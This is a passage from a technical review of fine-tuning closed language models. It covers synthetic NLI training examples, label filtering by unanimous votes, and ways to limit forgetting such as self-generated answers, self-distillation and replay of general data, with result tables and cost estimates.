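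On Challenge-OOD, long-complex data recovered 1.25 of the 5.13 points that GPT-4o-mini lost through fine-tuning (about 24%) and 2.82 of the 10.95 points that Gemini lost (about 26%). On Standard-OOD, long-complex data recovered 77% of GPT-4o-mini's loss, and short-simple data recovered 108%, which puts the fine-tuned model slightly ahead of the prompted one. Gemini had no loss on Standard-OOD. Command R has no prompted score, so its loss can't be calculated.

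Over five runs, long-complex data improves GPT-4o-mini's score on Challenge-OOD by slightly less than the 1.45 points gained from entropy selection, but only the gain from long-complex data is significant. One reason is that scores vary less between runs with long-complex data. On INLI-I, the standard deviation fell from 4.3 points with plain fine-tuning to 1.6 with long-complex data.

Two differences from the other two models could explain Command R's result. It was trained on examples from GPT-4o-mini, because having Command R label its own was too slow, and for only one epoch. Its drop on Challenge-OOD comes almost entirely from COPA-NLI and INLI-I, while its average on the three ANLI rounds fell by only 0.3 points. Training Command R on its own examples would show whether the source of the data matters.

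### Where the gains come from

These are the changes from plain fine-tuning on each test set, in points:

| Test set | GPT-4o-mini, short-simple | GPT-4o-mini, long-complex | Gemini, short-simple | Gemini, long-complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, average of three rounds | +0.33 | +2.53 | −1.66 | +2.98 |
| COPA-NLI | +0.08 | −0.30 | −3.92 | +0.58 |
| INLI-I | −9.40 | 0.00 | +0.26 | +7.02 |
| WANLI | +3.49 | +0.24 | −0.37 | +0.35 |
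| FEVER-NLI | +2.27 | +1.64 | +0.26 | +1.39 |
| SciTail | +9.12 | +4.17 | +10.97 | +5.53 |
| INLI-NLI | +4.55 | +5.62 | +0.34 | +2.50 |
| MNLI matched | +0.95 | +0.81 | −0.15 | +0.65 |
| MNLI mismatched | +1.42 | +0.83 | −0.17 | +0.69 |

SciTail, a school science dataset, accounts for half of GPT-4o-mini's gain from short-simple data on Standard-OOD and 97% of Gemini's. Without SciTail, the two kinds of data give GPT-4o-mini almost the same average gain (2.3 and 2.2 points), while Gemini gains only 0.1 points from short-simple data and 1.3 from long-complex data. Short-simple data is therefore better on Standard-OOD only because of SciTail, and long-complex data is the safer choice for a customer who doesn't know what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

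On Challenge-OOD, GPT-4o-mini's gain from long-complex data comes entirely from ANLI. This makes sense because ANLI's premises are also several sentences long. About half of Gemini's gain comes from ANLI and most of the rest from INLI-I.

The untuned model produces the synthetic labels, so training on them may pull the tuned model back towards its earlier answers. This is at most part of the explanation, because the version tuned with short-simple data scored 84.39% on SciTail, compared with 72.58% for the prompted Gemini.

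### Why simple examples fail on hard tests

Stacey and colleagues rated 50 examples from each source, as they had done for the selected human data:

| Source | Average difficulty (1–10) | Disputed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original SNLI data | 3.84 | 4% |
| Short-simple | 3.40 | 4% |
| Long-complex | 4.52 | 12% |

By default, the model wrote examples that were easier than the human ones they replaced. They added new subjects to the training data but no harder reasoning. Making the premise longer didn't solve this. Long-simple data had the lowest Challenge-OOD score, probably because adding three irrelevant sentences to a premise doesn't make a hypothesis about one sentence harder to judge.

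Difficulty doesn't fully explain these results. Short-simple data raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 59.27% to 64.42% on the examples in MNLI's matched test set that Cosma and colleagues had classed as hard, while long-complex data raised it only to 60.06%. Short-simple data also improved performance by 3.5 points on WANLI, which is in the harder group.

GPT-4o-mini's loss on Challenge-OOD comes mostly from INLI-I, where the correct answer is always entailment. Its score there fell by 9.4 points, while its score on INLI-NLI, the rest of the INLI collection, rose by 4.6. The simple examples seem to have made the model stricter about what counts as entailment, which raises its scores on some test sets and lowers them on others. If INLI-I makes up a quarter of INLI, the net gain on the whole collection is about one point with short-simple data and about four with long-complex data.

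Command R lost 8.7 points on INLI-I in the same way. Gemini's accuracy fell on COPA-NLI and ANLI but not on INLI-I, so a lack of hard examples is a more likely explanation for its losses.

### The unanimity filter

Without the rule that all eight labels must agree, long-complex data would have been a failure. These are GPT-4o-mini's scores with and without the filter:

| Training data | Filter | Challenge-OOD | Standard-OOD |
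|---|---|---|---|
| Long-complex | No | 58.61 | 82.56 |
| | Yes | 60.87 | 82.24 |
| MNLI-domain | No | 58.62 | 83.35 |
| | Yes | 58.90 | 83.20 |

The MNLI-domain data consists of short texts that an older GPT-3 model wrote in the style of MNLI's training genres, with labels from GPT-4o-mini. The filter made almost no difference on this data, presumably because GPT-4o-mini already labels simple examples consistently. With the long-complex data, the filter added 2.26 points on Challenge-OOD. Scores rose by 11.1 points on INLI-I and 5.2 on ANLI's third round, but fell by about two points each on COPA-NLI and WANLI.

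A similar filter had the opposite effect on human data, where keeping only the uncertain examples that the model labelled correctly removed the gain on Challenge-OOD. People had labelled that data, so the model could learn from the examples it got wrong. The model labels synthetic examples itself, so when its eight answers differ, there is no reliable label to learn from.

A simple calculation shows what the filter does to hard examples. If each vote is correct with probability p, and the votes are independent, all eight are correct with probability p⁸:

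| Chance that one vote is correct | Chance that all eight are correct |
|---|---|
| 98% | 85% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 60% | 2% |

Suppose the model writes 1,000 easy examples with p = 98% and 1,000 hard ones with p = 80%. The filter keeps about 851 of the easy examples and 168 of the hard ones, so the hard share falls from 50% to 16%. To keep 500 hard examples, the customer would have to generate about 3,000 of them. This is one reason to ask for more difficulty in the prompt than the final file needs.

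If votes really were independent, unanimous mistakes would be extremely rare. At p = 80%, the chance of eight wrong votes is about 1 in 400,000. But the votes come from the same model with the same prompt, so a mistake in one is likely to recur in the others. Here is an invented set of 1,000 candidates:

| Candidates | Chance that one vote is correct | Kept with the right label | Kept with the wrong label |
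|---|---|---|---|
| 700 the model understands | 98% | 596 | 0 |
| 200 it is unsure about | 60% | 3 | 0 |
| 100 it consistently misreads | 2% | 0 | 85 |

A single vote would give 19% wrong labels. The filter reduces this to about 12%. Almost all the remaining errors are in examples that the model mislabels the same way every time, so more votes wouldn't remove them. In the long-complex examples that Stacey and colleagues rated, 12% of the labels were also disputed after filtering, but that figure is rough because it comes from only 50 examples.

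Each strategy is meant to produce a particular label, so a customer can also catch consistent mistakes by discarding any example whose unanimous label differs from the intended one. Using a second model for some of the votes helps too, since two models are less likely to mislabel an example in the same way. The customer can then read 50 of the remaining examples to check whether the error rate is tolerable.

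The votes can cost more than the training. If half the candidates pass, the customer needs 3,000 candidates and 24,000 votes to get 1,500 examples. At the earlier price of $0.0008 per prompted request, the votes cost about $19, compared with $5 for the fine-tuning job. Stopping at the first disagreement saves most of the votes on doubtful examples.

The customer also has to count how many examples of each label remain after filtering. If agreement is lowest on neutral examples, for instance, too few of them will pass the filter, and the customer will have to generate more.

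### Matching the subject of the test

Stacey and colleagues found no benefit on MNLI from synthetic data that covers the subjects the model will meet later. Their MNLI-domain data covers the genres of MNLI's matched test set and their short-simple data doesn't, yet the two gave almost equal accuracy on that set, at 87.79% and 87.88% respectively. The MNLI-domain data raised accuracy by 1.1 points on the mismatched set, whose genres it doesn't cover, and by 0.9 points on the matched set.

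The comparison may understate the benefit of matching. The older GPT-3 model that wrote the MNLI-domain texts was much weaker than GPT-4o-mini, and the texts' lower quality may have cancelled out a benefit from their subject. Plain fine-tuning also scored about 87% on both sets, which left little room for improvement.

Varied human data reduces the benefit of synthetic data too. When Stacey and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on MNLI, which covers five genres, the gains on Standard-OOD disappeared:

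| Training data | Challenge-OOD | Standard-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI only | 56.76 | 85.60 |
| With short-simple data | 56.50 | 85.55 |
| With long-complex data | 58.32 | 85.86 |

One reason is that the model scored 85.58% on SciTail after training on MNLI alone, compared with 72.55% after training on SNLI, so the biggest loss that synthetic data had repaired in the SNLI experiment did not occur. Long-complex data still raised the Challenge-OOD score by 1.56 points, but two thirds of this gain came from INLI-I, where the score hadn't changed at all in the SNLI experiment. The overall gain is similar in both experiments, but it isn't clear what kind of reasoning the examples improve.

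A customer whose human data comes from a single source has the most to gain from synthetic examples on new subjects. If the data comes from many sources, only the complex examples are likely to be worth the cost.

### Writing examples for a known target

Matching can work very well when the customer has real inputs from the new domain, even without labels. Leemann, Petridis and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-GDA*, adapted small open NLI models to check whether a system's answers follow from the documents it retrieved. For each document in the target domain, their method works as follows:

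1. A language model writes new claims in the style of the real answers. Some contain only facts from the document, and others add something it doesn't support.
2. A teacher model, which is usually more accurate but slower, estimates the probability r that the document entails each claim.
3. Other tools rephrase the claims or delete a sentence from them, to add variety.
4. The method updates r for each rewritten claim and keeps the most useful claims.

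To update r, the teacher estimates the probability t that the old claim entails the new one. The new estimate is:

r′ = r · t + (1 − r) · (1 − t)

If r = 0.90 and t = 0.95, r′ is 0.86, and after three such rewrites it is 0.79. The label becomes less certain with every rewrite, as it should. The second term is harder to justify, because a rewrite that changes the meaning of an unsupported claim seldom makes it supported. If r and t are both 0.1, for example, the formula gives 0.82, which is far too high. The error matters little as long as most rewrites keep the meaning.

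To choose among the claims, the method gives each one a score, and a lower score is better:

score = distance² + λ₁ · label doubt − λ₂ · current loss

The distance is measured to the nearest real claim about the same document. Label doubt is high when r disagrees with the assigned label, and the current loss is high when the small model gets the claim wrong. The two λ values weight the terms. The best claims are therefore realistic, reliably labelled and still difficult for the model.

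The results for DeBERTaV2, averaged over four datasets, show what each part contributes. The scores are areas under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the model ranks a random supported claim above a random unsupported one:

| Training | AUC | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| None on the target domain | 0.708 | 0% |
| Synthetic claims from a prompt | 0.858 | 84% |
| Also rewritten claims, chosen at random | 0.835 | 71% |
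| Also rewritten claims, chosen by score | 0.878 | 96% |
| Human-labelled target data | 0.885 | 100% |

Simple prompting closed most of the gap, and unfiltered rewriting made the data worse. The adapted model also did better than a prompted GPT-4o-mini (0.852) and almost as well as GPT-4o (0.883), at about a tenth of the running time. However, Leemann and colleagues tuned the settings on a small labelled validation set over 50 trials per dataset, which would be expensive with a fine-tuning service.

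The training file in *Auto-GDA* imitates the target domain, so the paper doesn't show that a model will handle the next new domain. Still, a customer of a closed model can easily copy its first step, which is to use real documents as premises. The support company could take the help articles for its new product and have the model write some answers that the articles support and some that they don't.

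### Much larger synthetic sets

Earlier projects added far more synthetic examples. WANLI, the source of one of the test sets, has about 103,000 training examples. *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models* (Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) points out that only 15% of the finished examples were contradictions, even though WANLI's designers put equal numbers of each label in GPT-3's prompts.

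Hosseini and colleagues built GNLI, a set of 684,929 examples in 38 domains, without human labelling. One large model wrote premises of about 21 or 60 words, and a second wrote a hypothesis and label for each. They had adapted the second model to MNLI by prompt tuning, which trains only a short sequence of numbers placed before the input. The three labels were almost equally common. A much smaller generator produced hypotheses that mostly copied part of the premise or added a negation.

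Three of the researchers checked 500 examples. GNLI's labels matched the majority judgement in 80% of the cases that had a majority, and in 90% of the cases where all three agreed. The labels are considerably noisier than those in the long-complex data.

They then trained T5, an open model, in three sizes and tested it on eleven sets for judging whether a text is consistent with its source. The table gives average AUC, multiplied by 100:

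| Training data | 60 million parameters | 770 million | 11 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 63.48 | 77.84 | 82.79 |
| WANLI | 65.21 | 79.72 | 83.72 |
| MNLI, ANLI and WANLI together | 65.33 | 82.20 | 85.69 |
| GNLI | 72.06 | 84.72 | 85.75 |

GNLI's advantage over the three older sets combined falls from 6.7 points for the smallest model to 0.1 for the largest. Larger models probably benefit less from examples on new subjects because they already learned about those subjects in pretraining. This suggests that adding hundreds of thousands of examples would do little for a closed model, although the experiment didn't test any closed models.

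Hosseini and colleagues also found that T5 needed about 300,000 synthetic examples for good results in most cases. GPT-4o-mini improved with 1,500, but it could already do the task, and the other 8,500 examples in its training file were human-written. Stacey and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini costs $5 with a file of fixed size, but would cost about $55 if WANLI were added to 10,000 human examples, or about $340 if GNLI were added instead.

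### Adding inferences the model can already make

A model can sometimes draw a conclusion from a text in its prompt but not after fine-tuning on the same text. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, used this difference to write training data for Gemini 1.5 Flash, a closed model.

In one dataset, the training sentences name a fictional celebrity before describing her, for example as the director of a particular film. In the test, the model is given the description and has to choose from four names. After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy was close to zero because the model chose names that had followed descriptions in other training examples. When the whole dataset was in the prompt, the model made almost no mistakes.

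They added two kinds of inference to the training data:

- **From single sentences:** The model rephrases and reverses each statement. "Engineering is simpler than science" also gives "Science is more complex than engineering".
- **From the whole dataset:** The model reads all the documents together and writes out what follows from combining one of them with the rest.

With these additions, the fine-tuned model did about as well on the celebrity test as the model with everything in its prompt. It also improved on made-up comparisons, on syllogisms and on a larger set of facts about 110 invented categories. It remained weak on categories for which the training data gave only one fact.

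Any customer can use this method, since it only changes the training file. A company could use it to add the consequences of its own rules, so that "The Harbour plan replaced the Basic plan" also appears as "The Basic plan was replaced by the Harbour plan". But the experiments test knowledge of new facts, not classification. The prompt for single sentences also contains examples of reversal, which several of the tests measure. The gain therefore shows that a customer can prepare a model for a kind of inference they expect, but it is weaker evidence that the method helps with kinds they don't expect.

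### Variety in form and detail

Even with a list of subjects, a model that writes 1,500 examples from similar prompts may keep reusing the same sentence patterns, names and amounts. In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026), Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues tried to prevent this repetition in data for function calling, where a model turns a request into a call to a program, such as a stock price lookup with a particular ticker.

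One method first chooses a function and its values, then has the model write a matching request. In each round, the model proposes several requests. The method discards invalid ones, then scores and ranks the rest by how much each would add to the collection's variety in words, grammar and meaning. The model then receives new instructions based on the scores and proposes more requests.

They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, on 1,793 of these examples and compared it with the same model fine-tuned on equally large samples from two earlier synthetic sets, ToolACE and APIGen. The test was a public benchmark that none of them had trained on:

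| Type of request | Varied data | ToolACE | APIGen | No fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One function available | 82.0 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 50.0 |
| Choose one of several functions | 91.0 | 79.0 | 82.0 | 53.0 |
| Several calls to one function | 82.0 | 77.5 | 72.5 | 48.5 |
| Several calls, several functions | 80.0 | 55.0 | 83.5 | 34.5 |
| No suitable function | 92.9 | 95.4 | 97.5 | 1.3 |
| All types together | 85.2 | 77.8 | 77.1 | 38.3 |

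The model trained on the varied data did best overall, but it was more likely than the other two to call a function when none was suitable.

Variety may not be the only cause of the improvement. Greenstein and colleagues also offered the model similar but wrong functions alongside the right one, which makes the training examples harder. They didn't fine-tune a model on the same data without the extra variety, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

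In a simpler version of the idea, a customer can generate a few hundred examples, find the most common names, numbers and opening words, and tell the model to avoid them in the next batch.

### How much human data to keep

In *A little human data goes a long way* (2024), Ashok and May found that replacing human-labelled data with synthetic data can lower accuracy on familiar inputs. According to Stacey and colleagues, they didn't measure accuracy on unfamiliar ones. In the closed-model experiments, human examples still made up 85% of the training data, and accuracy on SNLI never changed by more than about 0.2 points.

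Stacey and colleagues tested larger replacements only for entropy selection, so the best share of synthetic data is unknown. Part of the gain from fine-tuning also comes from the labelling conventions in human examples, which the untuned model hasn't been trained on when it labels its own examples. It therefore makes sense to start with 15% long-complex data and increase the share only if accuracy on familiar inputs stays the same and performance on the development set improves further.

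## Keeping the training data close to the model's earlier behaviour

Selecting harder questions and writing new ones change the questions in the training file, but the answers matter too. An answer that the model assigns a low probability has a high loss, so training on it usually moves the model further from its earlier state than training on an answer the model might have written itself.

Some of that push may be unrelated to the task. Suppose a help article allows refunds within 30 days, and a support reply promises 60. An untuned model asked to check the reply might write, "The reply isn't supported, because the article gives 30 days." If the training file has "REJECT. Period wrong (30d)" instead, the model has to learn the company's shorthand as well as the judgement, and the new style may carry over to other tasks. Researchers use the term "catastrophic forgetting" when training makes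 a model lose earlier abilities.

### Perplexity and divergence

**Perplexity** measures how improbable a text is under a model. For an answer of N tokens, it is

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) · Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | question and earlier tokens)]

The minimum perplexity is 1, when the model assigns every token a probability of 1. Four tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 have a perplexity of 1.22. If the second probability is 0.02 instead of 0.8, the perplexity rises to 3.06, so a single unlikely token can largely determine the perplexity of a short answer.

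**Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence** measures how far one probability distribution is from another. With P for the untuned model and Q for the tuned one, it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(answer) · ln[P(answer) / Q(answer)]

It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Here is an invented example with three possible answers to one question:

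| Answer | Untuned | Tuned on its own wording | Tuned on the reference wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, in the model's usual wording | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Correct, in the reference wording | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Wrong | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| KL divergence from the untuned model | 0 | 0.31 | 1.49 |

For the model tuned on its own wording, the three terms are −0.203, −0.041 and 0.555, which add up to 0.31. Both tuned models are right 90% of the time, but the one tuned on the reference wording has moved almost five times as far from its earlier behaviour.

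### Divergence and forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that this distance predicts forgetting. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B, an open model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. For each task they used both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with dozens of settings. They then tested the models on six benchmarks of other abilities. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning had forgotten less.

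They measured the KL divergence on inputs from the new task, so they needed no data from the old tasks. In the language models, a quadratic function of this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a small image experiment, it explained 96%, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%.

The image experiment also suggests that the training answers matter more than the training algorithm. The network had to tell even digits from odd ones, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct. Ordinary supervised training used arbitrary correct digits as labels. When the researchers instead calculated the correct labels closest to the network's existing answers, supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

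A simple way to find answers close to the model's own is to sample from the model and discard the wrong ones. In the invented example, the two correct wordings have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.10, and discarding wrong answers preserves that ratio of five to one. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal prove that, of all distributions with only correct answers, the resulting distribution is closest to the original, as measured by the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(Q ‖ P). On the chemistry task, training only on the model's own correct answers worked about as well as full reinforcement learning, but the researchers drew new samples throughout training, which a customer who uploads a fixed file can't do.

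If the provider returns output probabilities, a customer with a labelling task can run the untuned and tuned models on the same development questions and calculate the divergence between their label probabilities. When two training files give equal accuracy on familiar inputs, the one that produces the smaller divergence is probably safer. The evidence comes from one 3-billion-parameter language model and a toy network, and *RL's Razor* doesn't explain why a larger divergence disrupts other abilities.

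### Having the model write the training answers

The first practical procedure replaces reference answers with the model's own wherever possible:

1. Have the untuned model answer each training question without seeing the reference answer, several times if the budget allows.
2. Keep an answer that agrees with the reference.
3. If none agrees, show the model the reference and ask for a version in its own words.
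4. If the rewritten answer is still wrong, use the reference itself.
5. Fine-tune on the original questions with these answers.

An early version had only the rewriting. Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, gave an open model, Llama-2-7b-chat, each question with its reference answer and asked for a response of its own, using the reference as a guide. Where they could check the final answer automatically, they kept the original if the rewrite disagreed with it. They then compared training on original and rewritten answers:

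| Trained on | Answers | Function calls | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 19.6 | 29.4 | 13.4 |
| Function calls | Original | 34.8 | 21.5 | 9.8 |
| | Rewritten | 36.6 | 29.1 | 15.2 |
| Programming | Original | 3.6 | 23.2 | 18.9 |
| | Rewritten | 8.0 | 24.9 | 18.3 |

After training on function calls, rewriting recovered 96% of the loss in mathematics. After training on programming, it recovered only about a quarter of the losses in mathematics and function calls. Rewriting also recovered only part of the loss for the newer Llama 3 8B. Training it on function calls lowered its mathematics score from 81.6% to 77.8%, and rewriting brought it back up to 79.5%.

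Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, compared rewriting with answers that the model produced without help. For the unaided answers, they sampled up to 32 per question and kept correct ones. These are the results for Llama 3 8B after training on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, as percentage changes from the untuned model's scores:

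| Training answers | Average perplexity | Other tasks | Python problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.83 | −34.7% | −2.2% |
| Rewritten from the reference | 1.69 | −5.3% | −9.6% |
| The model's own, checked | 1.16 | +3.1% | +1.6% |

Training on the model's own answers worked best, and rewriting prevented most of the forgetting but hurt performance on the trained task. The human answers made the model worse even at Python, so no customer would have used it. The learning rate was a large part of the problem. At a rate 200 times lower, training on the same human answers lowered scores on other tasks by only 1.6% and raised the Python score by 1.3%. If the service offers a learning-rate multiplier, lowering it is a simple alternative to try before rewriting 10,000 answers.

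Wu and colleagues then tested whether a few improbable tokens cause the damage. They excluded from the training loss every token of the human answers with a perplexity above 2.5 (a probability below 0.4), which removed about 24% of the tokens. For Gemma 2 2B, this reduced the drop in performance on other tasks from 38% to zero. But excluding a random quarter of the tokens reduced it to 8.6%, so improbable tokens aren't the whole explanation. Excluding improbable tokens rather than random ones made more difference on the trained task, where the score fell by 15.6% with random removal and didn't fall when only improbable tokens were removed.

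Customers of an ordinary fine-tuning service can't leave individual tokens out of the loss, but they can change the answers in the training file. The untuned version of the same model is the natural choice to write those answers. For Gemma, selecting the tokens to leave out with a larger model, even one from the same family, gave worse results than using Gemma's own probabilities.

Two other methods train on the model's own answer whenever it is correct. *Selective Self-Rehearsal* (2024) otherwise uses the reference answer. It matched ordinary fine-tuning at recognising unanswerable questions in familiar data and did better on other datasets for the same task. When the model's answer is wrong, *Selective Self-to-Supervised Fine-Tuning for Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) tries a paraphrase of the reference before using the reference itself. With Mistral-7B, an open model, more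 than half of its training answers were the model's own.

At the earlier price of $0.0008 per prompted request, one answer to each of 10,000 questions costs $8, and 32 answers to each cost $256. Longer answers would cost more. Stopping at the first correct answer avoids most of the extra cost on easy questions.

### Successors in 2026

In more recent methods, the model learns from its own answers as they change during training. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), the same model acts as student and teacher. The student gets only the question, while the teacher also gets an example answer. Training moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's on answers the student has just written.

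On a tool-use task with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, the teacher's KL divergence from the untuned model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way. The teacher got every question right, up from 42% without an example, but each example answered the question being asked.

They also taught the model facts about natural disasters in 2025. Some test questions asked about the facts directly, while others only depended on them, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year. On the indirect questions, the model scored 80% with ordinary fine-tuning and 98% with the new method.

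A third experiment used medical questions with answers but no reasoning to train Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model:

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 4,612 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 23.5 | 3,273 |
| Self-distillation | 43.7 | 4,180 |

Ordinary fine-tuning shortened the model's reasoning and made it worse at the task it was being trained on. At least for this model, this supports the earlier guess that training a reasoning model on answers without reasoning can do more harm than the same training did to GPT-4o-mini.

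Most customers can't copy the method, because it needs new answers generated throughout training and the probabilities of individual tokens. It also takes about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. These customers can only collect the teacher's answers once and upload them. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues tested this simpler version, and it beat ordinary fine-tuning but not the full method.

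*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a less favourable result for a similar shortcut, fine-tuning on the teacher's successful answers. This did much worse on new programming problems than training on the student's own changing answers, and it caused more forgetting.

Showing the model the reference answer creates another problem. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found that a teacher with a lot of information about the solution expresses less uncertainty in its reasoning, and the student picks up this confident style. The student then improves quickly on familiar mathematics problems but does worse on unfamiliar ones, where it needs to notice doubts and change its approach. Performance fell by up to 40% in experiments on four open models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Olmo families.

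The untuned model should therefore first answer without the reference, with rewriting as the fallback. Rewritten answers can also contain phrases such as "Based on the text", which the tuned model may repeat when there is no text, as Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues saw in their models. A customer can search the file for such phrases and delete them before training.

### Mixing in general data

The second procedure leaves the task answers unchanged and adds examples of other tasks, such as general questions, summaries and instructions with format rules. Researchers call this replay when the examples come from earlier training data. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) describes replay as the most widely adopted defence against forgetting.

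The best evidence on a closed model comes from Amazon's cloud business, which sells the service it tested. In AWS's *Building specialized AI without sacrificing intelligence* (2026), a company team fine-tuned Nova 2 Lite through Nova Forge to sort customer comments into 1,420 categories. It used 14,511 training examples and 861 test examples, and measured general knowledge with MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. These are the vendor's own figures:

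| Model | Training data | Task F1 | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova 2 Lite | None | 0.387 | 0.75 |
| | Customer data only | 0.554 | 0.47 |
| | 75% customer data, 25% Amazon's | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-30B | Customer data only | 0.555 | 0.004 |

Customer data alone raised the task score by 17 points and lowered MMLU accuracy by 28. The mixture won back almost the whole MMLU loss but kept only about two thirds of the task gain. (AWS gives the smaller gain as 12 points, but it is closer to 11 without rounding the starting score down.)

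The Qwen result suggests that forgotten knowledge isn't the only cause. Random guessing on MMLU's four options would score about 25%, so 0.4% means the model had almost stopped giving answers in the required form. In AWS's published example, Qwen responded to an algebra question with a customer-comment record, including a field for the customer's emotion. Part of Nova's drop may have the same cause. If so, a smaller number of varied examples might be enough to prevent that part of the drop.

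AWS tested only one mixture and didn't report repeated runs. It also didn't say whether Amazon's data replaced customer examples or was added to them. If it replaced them, the average category went from about ten examples to fewer than eight, which could explain the smaller task gain even if the general data did no harm.

The team also retrained all of Nova's weights instead of training a small adapter, but training only an adapter can still weaken a model's earlier abilities. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, Gemma's performance on other tasks fell 38% with an adapter and 32% when they trained all the weights.

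General data can improve performance on the trained task. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained models with 150 million parameters from scratch, then fine-tuned them on a limited amount of text from a target domain. Replaying general text helped the models learn as much as they would have from up to 1.87 times as much target data without replay. For models with 8 billion parameters, replay raised success at web navigation by 4.5% and accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%.

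Replay could also shorten training by letting the model train at a high learning rate without the usual forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that a lower rate reduces forgetting but needs proportionally more steps to reach the same loss on the new task. At a tenth of the rate, a customer who pays per epoch might pay ten times as much.

Customers of most closed models don't have the original training data. Nova Forge is an exception, and according to AWS's documentation, customers can mix in Amazon's data by adding just one block to the training configuration. With other closed models, a customer can use a public instruction dataset or have the untuned model answer a varied set of general requests. The model's own answers have the advantage of low perplexity, so using them combines the two procedures.

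### Retaining abilities and handling unfamiliar inputs

A tuned model can keep its general abilities and still do the task it was tuned for badly on unfamiliar inputs. Nova might answer history questions as well as before but misfile comments about a new product line. MMLU wouldn't detect that, and AWS didn't test the task on comments from a different source.

The studies measured different outcomes:

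| Work | Models trained | Other abilities | Trained task on unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 2 and 3 (open) | Yes | No |
| *Selective Self-Rehearsal* | Mistral 7B (open) | Yes | Yes, on other datasets |
| Wu and colleagues | Gemma, Llama and others (open) | Yes | Only as part of an average |
| *RL's Razor* | Qwen 2.5 3B (open) | Yes | No |
| Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 and Olmo 3 (open) | Yes | Yes, on indirect questions about new facts |
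| Kim and colleagues | Qwen, DeepSeek and Olmo (open) | No | Yes, in mathematics |
| AWS | Nova 2 Lite (closed), Qwen3-30B (open) | Yes | No |

Of these sources, only AWS fine-tuned a closed model, and it tested general data rather than answers the model had written itself. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini only to write answers for training Llama.

The two outcomes overlap when the untuned model already handles the unfamiliar inputs well. The NLI losses are an example, since Gemini did very well on COPA-NLI until fine-tuning lowered its accuracy. Keeping the model close to its earlier behaviour might preserve that skill. But if the untuned model can't do the task on the unfamiliar inputs, the customer needs new examples.

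They also overlap when one request needs both a trained skill and a general one. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the example of a mathematics problem whose answer must be in lowercase. A model that has learned more mathematics but can no longer follow format rules still fails. In that paper's experiments, fine-tuning lowered general-ability scores by 33.2 points on average. A customer whose requests often have extra instructions should include some of those requests in the out-of-distribution test.

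### Applying this to a closed model

Rewriting can do little when the answers are bare labels. Suppose the untuned model gives the correct label "neutral" a probability of 0.05. If the label is a single token, its perplexity is 20, and there is no more natural way to phrase it. Replacing it with the label the model gives the highest probability would train the model to repeat its mistake.

One way round this is to have the untuned model reason briefly before it gives the label, and keep the answer if the label is correct. The tuned model would then learn to reason in its own words, which might also restore some of the accuracy that Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues saw Olmo lose. The reasoning would make every later request longer and more expensive. None of the experiments with closed models has tested this on NLI.

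The method checks only the label, so it can train the model on its own faulty reasoning. Suppose the model reasons correctly on 800 of 1,000 questions, and on the other 200 its faulty reasoning reaches the right label by chance a third of the time, because there are three labels. The customer would keep about 867 answers, of which about 67, or 8%, would have faulty reasoning. As with synthetic labels, a second model or a manual check of a sample would catch some of these.

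Keeping only the answers that the model got right would remove the hardest questions from the training data, whereas entropy selection helped by adding them. Low perplexity is therefore useful for choosing between two correct answers to the same question, but not for choosing which questions to include. Falling back to the reference answer keeps the hard questions in the data.

If general data makes up 25% of a file of 10,000 examples, 7,500 are left for the task. This should reduce accuracy only slightly on SNLI, where even halving the file hardly lowered it. Accuracy could fall more on a task like Amazon's, which has few examples per category. Keeping all 10,000 task examples and adding 3,333 general ones would raise the cost of a $5 training job to about $6.70 if the examples were equally long. General answers are usually much longer than labels, so the cost would usually be higher. A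 customer who uses the tuned model only for labelling may not need any general data, unless it also improves results on the development set.

The provider's terms may restrict training on a model's outputs. The risk of breaching them is probably greatest when one provider's model writes the answers used to train another provider's model, and smaller when the untuned model writes them for its own tuned version on the same service. The customer should check both models' terms before generating the training file, and again before sending it to another provider.

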